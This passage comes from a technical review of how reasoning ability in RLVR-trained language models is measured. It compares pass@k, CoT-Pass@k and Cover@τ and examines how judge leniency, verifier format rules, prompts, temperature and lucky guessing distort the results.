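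The judge that Wen and colleagues used approved 90% of the original solutions and 92% of those with a wrong number in the middle. One larger judge approved 93% of each version, and another approved 98%. Missing reasoning also made little difference. The larger judges approved far fewer solutions when the final answer was wrong, but more of them when the reasoning agreed with that answer. Wen and colleagues' judge approved most solutions with wrong answers too. Mittal and Arike (2026) tested three frontier models as judges in *C2-Faith* and likewise found that they gave high marks for completeness when much of the reasoning was missing.

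These results seriously weaken CoT-Pass@K as a measure of sound reasoning, but they do not show that the judge would miss errors as large as treating a rhombus as a square. One altered number in a long solution resembles a typing mistake, which a lenient judge might reasonably overlook.

Taşaltı and colleagues also found that pass@k exceeded CoT-Pass@k by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models, the family that Wen and colleagues used, and by 4.1 points for newer models. Better reasoning in the newer models could explain part of this drop, but the judges missed most of the inserted errors, so a small gap is not good evidence of better reasoning. Token limits can also widen the gap, because a judge that runs out of tokens does not approve the reasoning.

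### Requiring a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues deal with guessing by requiring a model to succeed more often. Their metric, Cover@τ, is the share of questions on which the success probability is at least τ:

Cover@τ = (number of questions with s(x) ≥ τ) / (total number of questions)

Cover@τ is the relative size of the accessible set A_ε that Wu and colleagues define, with τ in place of ε and "at least" in place of "above". Dragoi and colleagues use much higher thresholds, such as 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose model A answers every question correctly half the time, while model B always solves half the questions and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but Cover@0.2 is 100% for A and 50% for B, and Cover@0.8 is 0% for A and 50% for B.

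They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ Cover@τ dτ

For k = 1 all thresholds have equal weight, but as k grows, thresholds near zero get more of the weight. At k = 1,024, thresholds below 0.0029 have 95% of the weight. Thresholds below the AIME guessing rate of 0.001 have 64%, which is also the random program's pass@1024.

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several RLVR methods and tested it on five types of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems. KL-Cov, in the table below, is designed to keep the model's outputs from becoming too uniform.

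| Model | pass@1 (%) | Cover@0.2 (%) | Cover@0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| KL-Cov | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |

On one of these types, probability problems, the base model did much better than the trained models at large k and at thresholds below 0.01, but its coverage dropped sharply by τ = 0.025. The threshold can also change the order of the trained models. On integration problems, GRPO led KL-Cov 66% to 62% at τ = 0.2 but trailed it 49% to 56% at τ = 0.8.

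G-Pass@k, which Junnan Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, requires a chosen share of k attempts to succeed. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) recommends requiring repeated correct answers as a defence against guessing. A model that guesses uniformly among five options has only a 0.6% chance of being right in at least six of ten attempts. The defence fails if the model has a fixed preference for the option that happens to be correct.

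A high threshold also changes what is measured, because it excludes valid solutions that a model rarely finds. Cover@0.2 does not count a solution found once in 100 attempts, although a few hundred completions would usually include it. RLVR is meant to make success more frequent, so a trained model can score higher than its base model at τ = 0.2 without having found any new solutions. To study what the base model could already solve, τ should be set just above the measured rates of guessing and false acceptance.

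### Format, prompt and temperature

A strict verifier can miss all of a base model's correct answers. The exact-match verifier in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), for example, removes some differences in notation but does not count 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. Suppose a base model finds the correct answer in half its attempts but writes only one in 10,000 of those answers in the required format. Its measured success probability is 0.00005, and 8,192 attempts have a 34% chance of including a recorded success. Training that taught only the format would raise the measured probability to 0.5.

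ProRL had been trained on Reasoning Gym and usually followed its format, while the base model often did not. Wu and colleagues therefore made the instructions clearer and looked for the answer first inside the expected tags, then in the last box, and finally in the text after the model's reasoning. They also converted scientific notation and evaluated unfinished arithmetic such as 2√16 + 5√4 − 3. They suggest that better formatting may still explain some of ProRL's gains.

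Looser rules can have the opposite effect. On boxnet, a planning task, Wu and colleagues took the first value when a response gave a list instead of the single value required. This recovers some badly formatted answers but may also accept a response that lists several possibilities.

The prompt affects the success probability. In Taşaltı and colleagues' multilingual tests, switching between a model's long-reasoning and direct-answer modes reversed which language it appeared to be better at. Raising the token limit changed pass@64 by more than 50 points. A prompt could even contain the solution, which would make almost any answer likely enough to sample, so a claim about a model's support has to specify the prompt.

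Temperature can matter just as much. Take a solution that needs three unusual choices, each between two tokens, where the model gives the right token a probability of 0.05 at temperature 1. If the other steps always succeed, the results without truncation are:

| Temperature | Probability of each choice | Success probability | Chance of a success in 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0073 | 0.0000004 | 0.3% |
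| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.000125 | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.0019 | Over 99.99% |

A higher temperature does not always help, because it also makes mistakes more likely at every other step. Zhou suggests, without testing it, that changing the temperature should not restore a correct solution once training has made it almost impossible. Whether that holds depends on how improbable the solution has become. If the solution needs one token with a probability of one in a million, a temperature of 1.5 raises that to about one in 10,000 in a two-token choice, and 8,192 attempts would find it more often than not. If it needs three such tokens, the same number of attempts would almost certainly not find it.

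### Answers that are hard to guess

The guessing objection is much weaker for proofs, programs and other long answers. If a guess has a one-in-a-billion chance of being correct, the chance of getting a correct answer in 8,192 guesses is less than one in 100,000. Even one success is then strong evidence that the model can produce a solution, provided the verifier is reliable. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that proof checkers are more thorough than unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones.

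Even a long answer can be easy to get right by chance. A program that prints a random yes or no for each of ten tests passes them all about once in 1,000 attempts, as often as a random guess at an AIME answer is correct. If each test instead requires a whole number from 0 to 999, random outputs pass all ten with probability 10⁻³⁰. Similarly, if the connections in a graph are roughly independent, a random three-colouring gives every connected pair different colours about once in 3,300 attempts for a graph with 20 connections, and about once in 37 billion for one with 60.

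Programming benchmarks can therefore help test whether shrinkage is only a loss of lucky guesses. Wen and colleagues report that the developers of AceReason, another RLVR model, found that it kept its lead over the base model on LiveCodeBench v6, and concluded that the base model was probably guessing on other tasks. But when Wu and colleagues allowed 2,048 attempts per problem, the 7-billion-parameter AceReason model solved 63.4% of that benchmark and its base model solved 64.1%. On the 323 questions of LiveCodeBench v5, ProRL failed to solve 21 that its base model had solved (losses) and solved 10 that its base model had not (gains). If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided towards losses would occur about 3.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that some shrinkage remains when answers are hard to guess, although weak tests could have accepted some of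 the base model's wrong programs.
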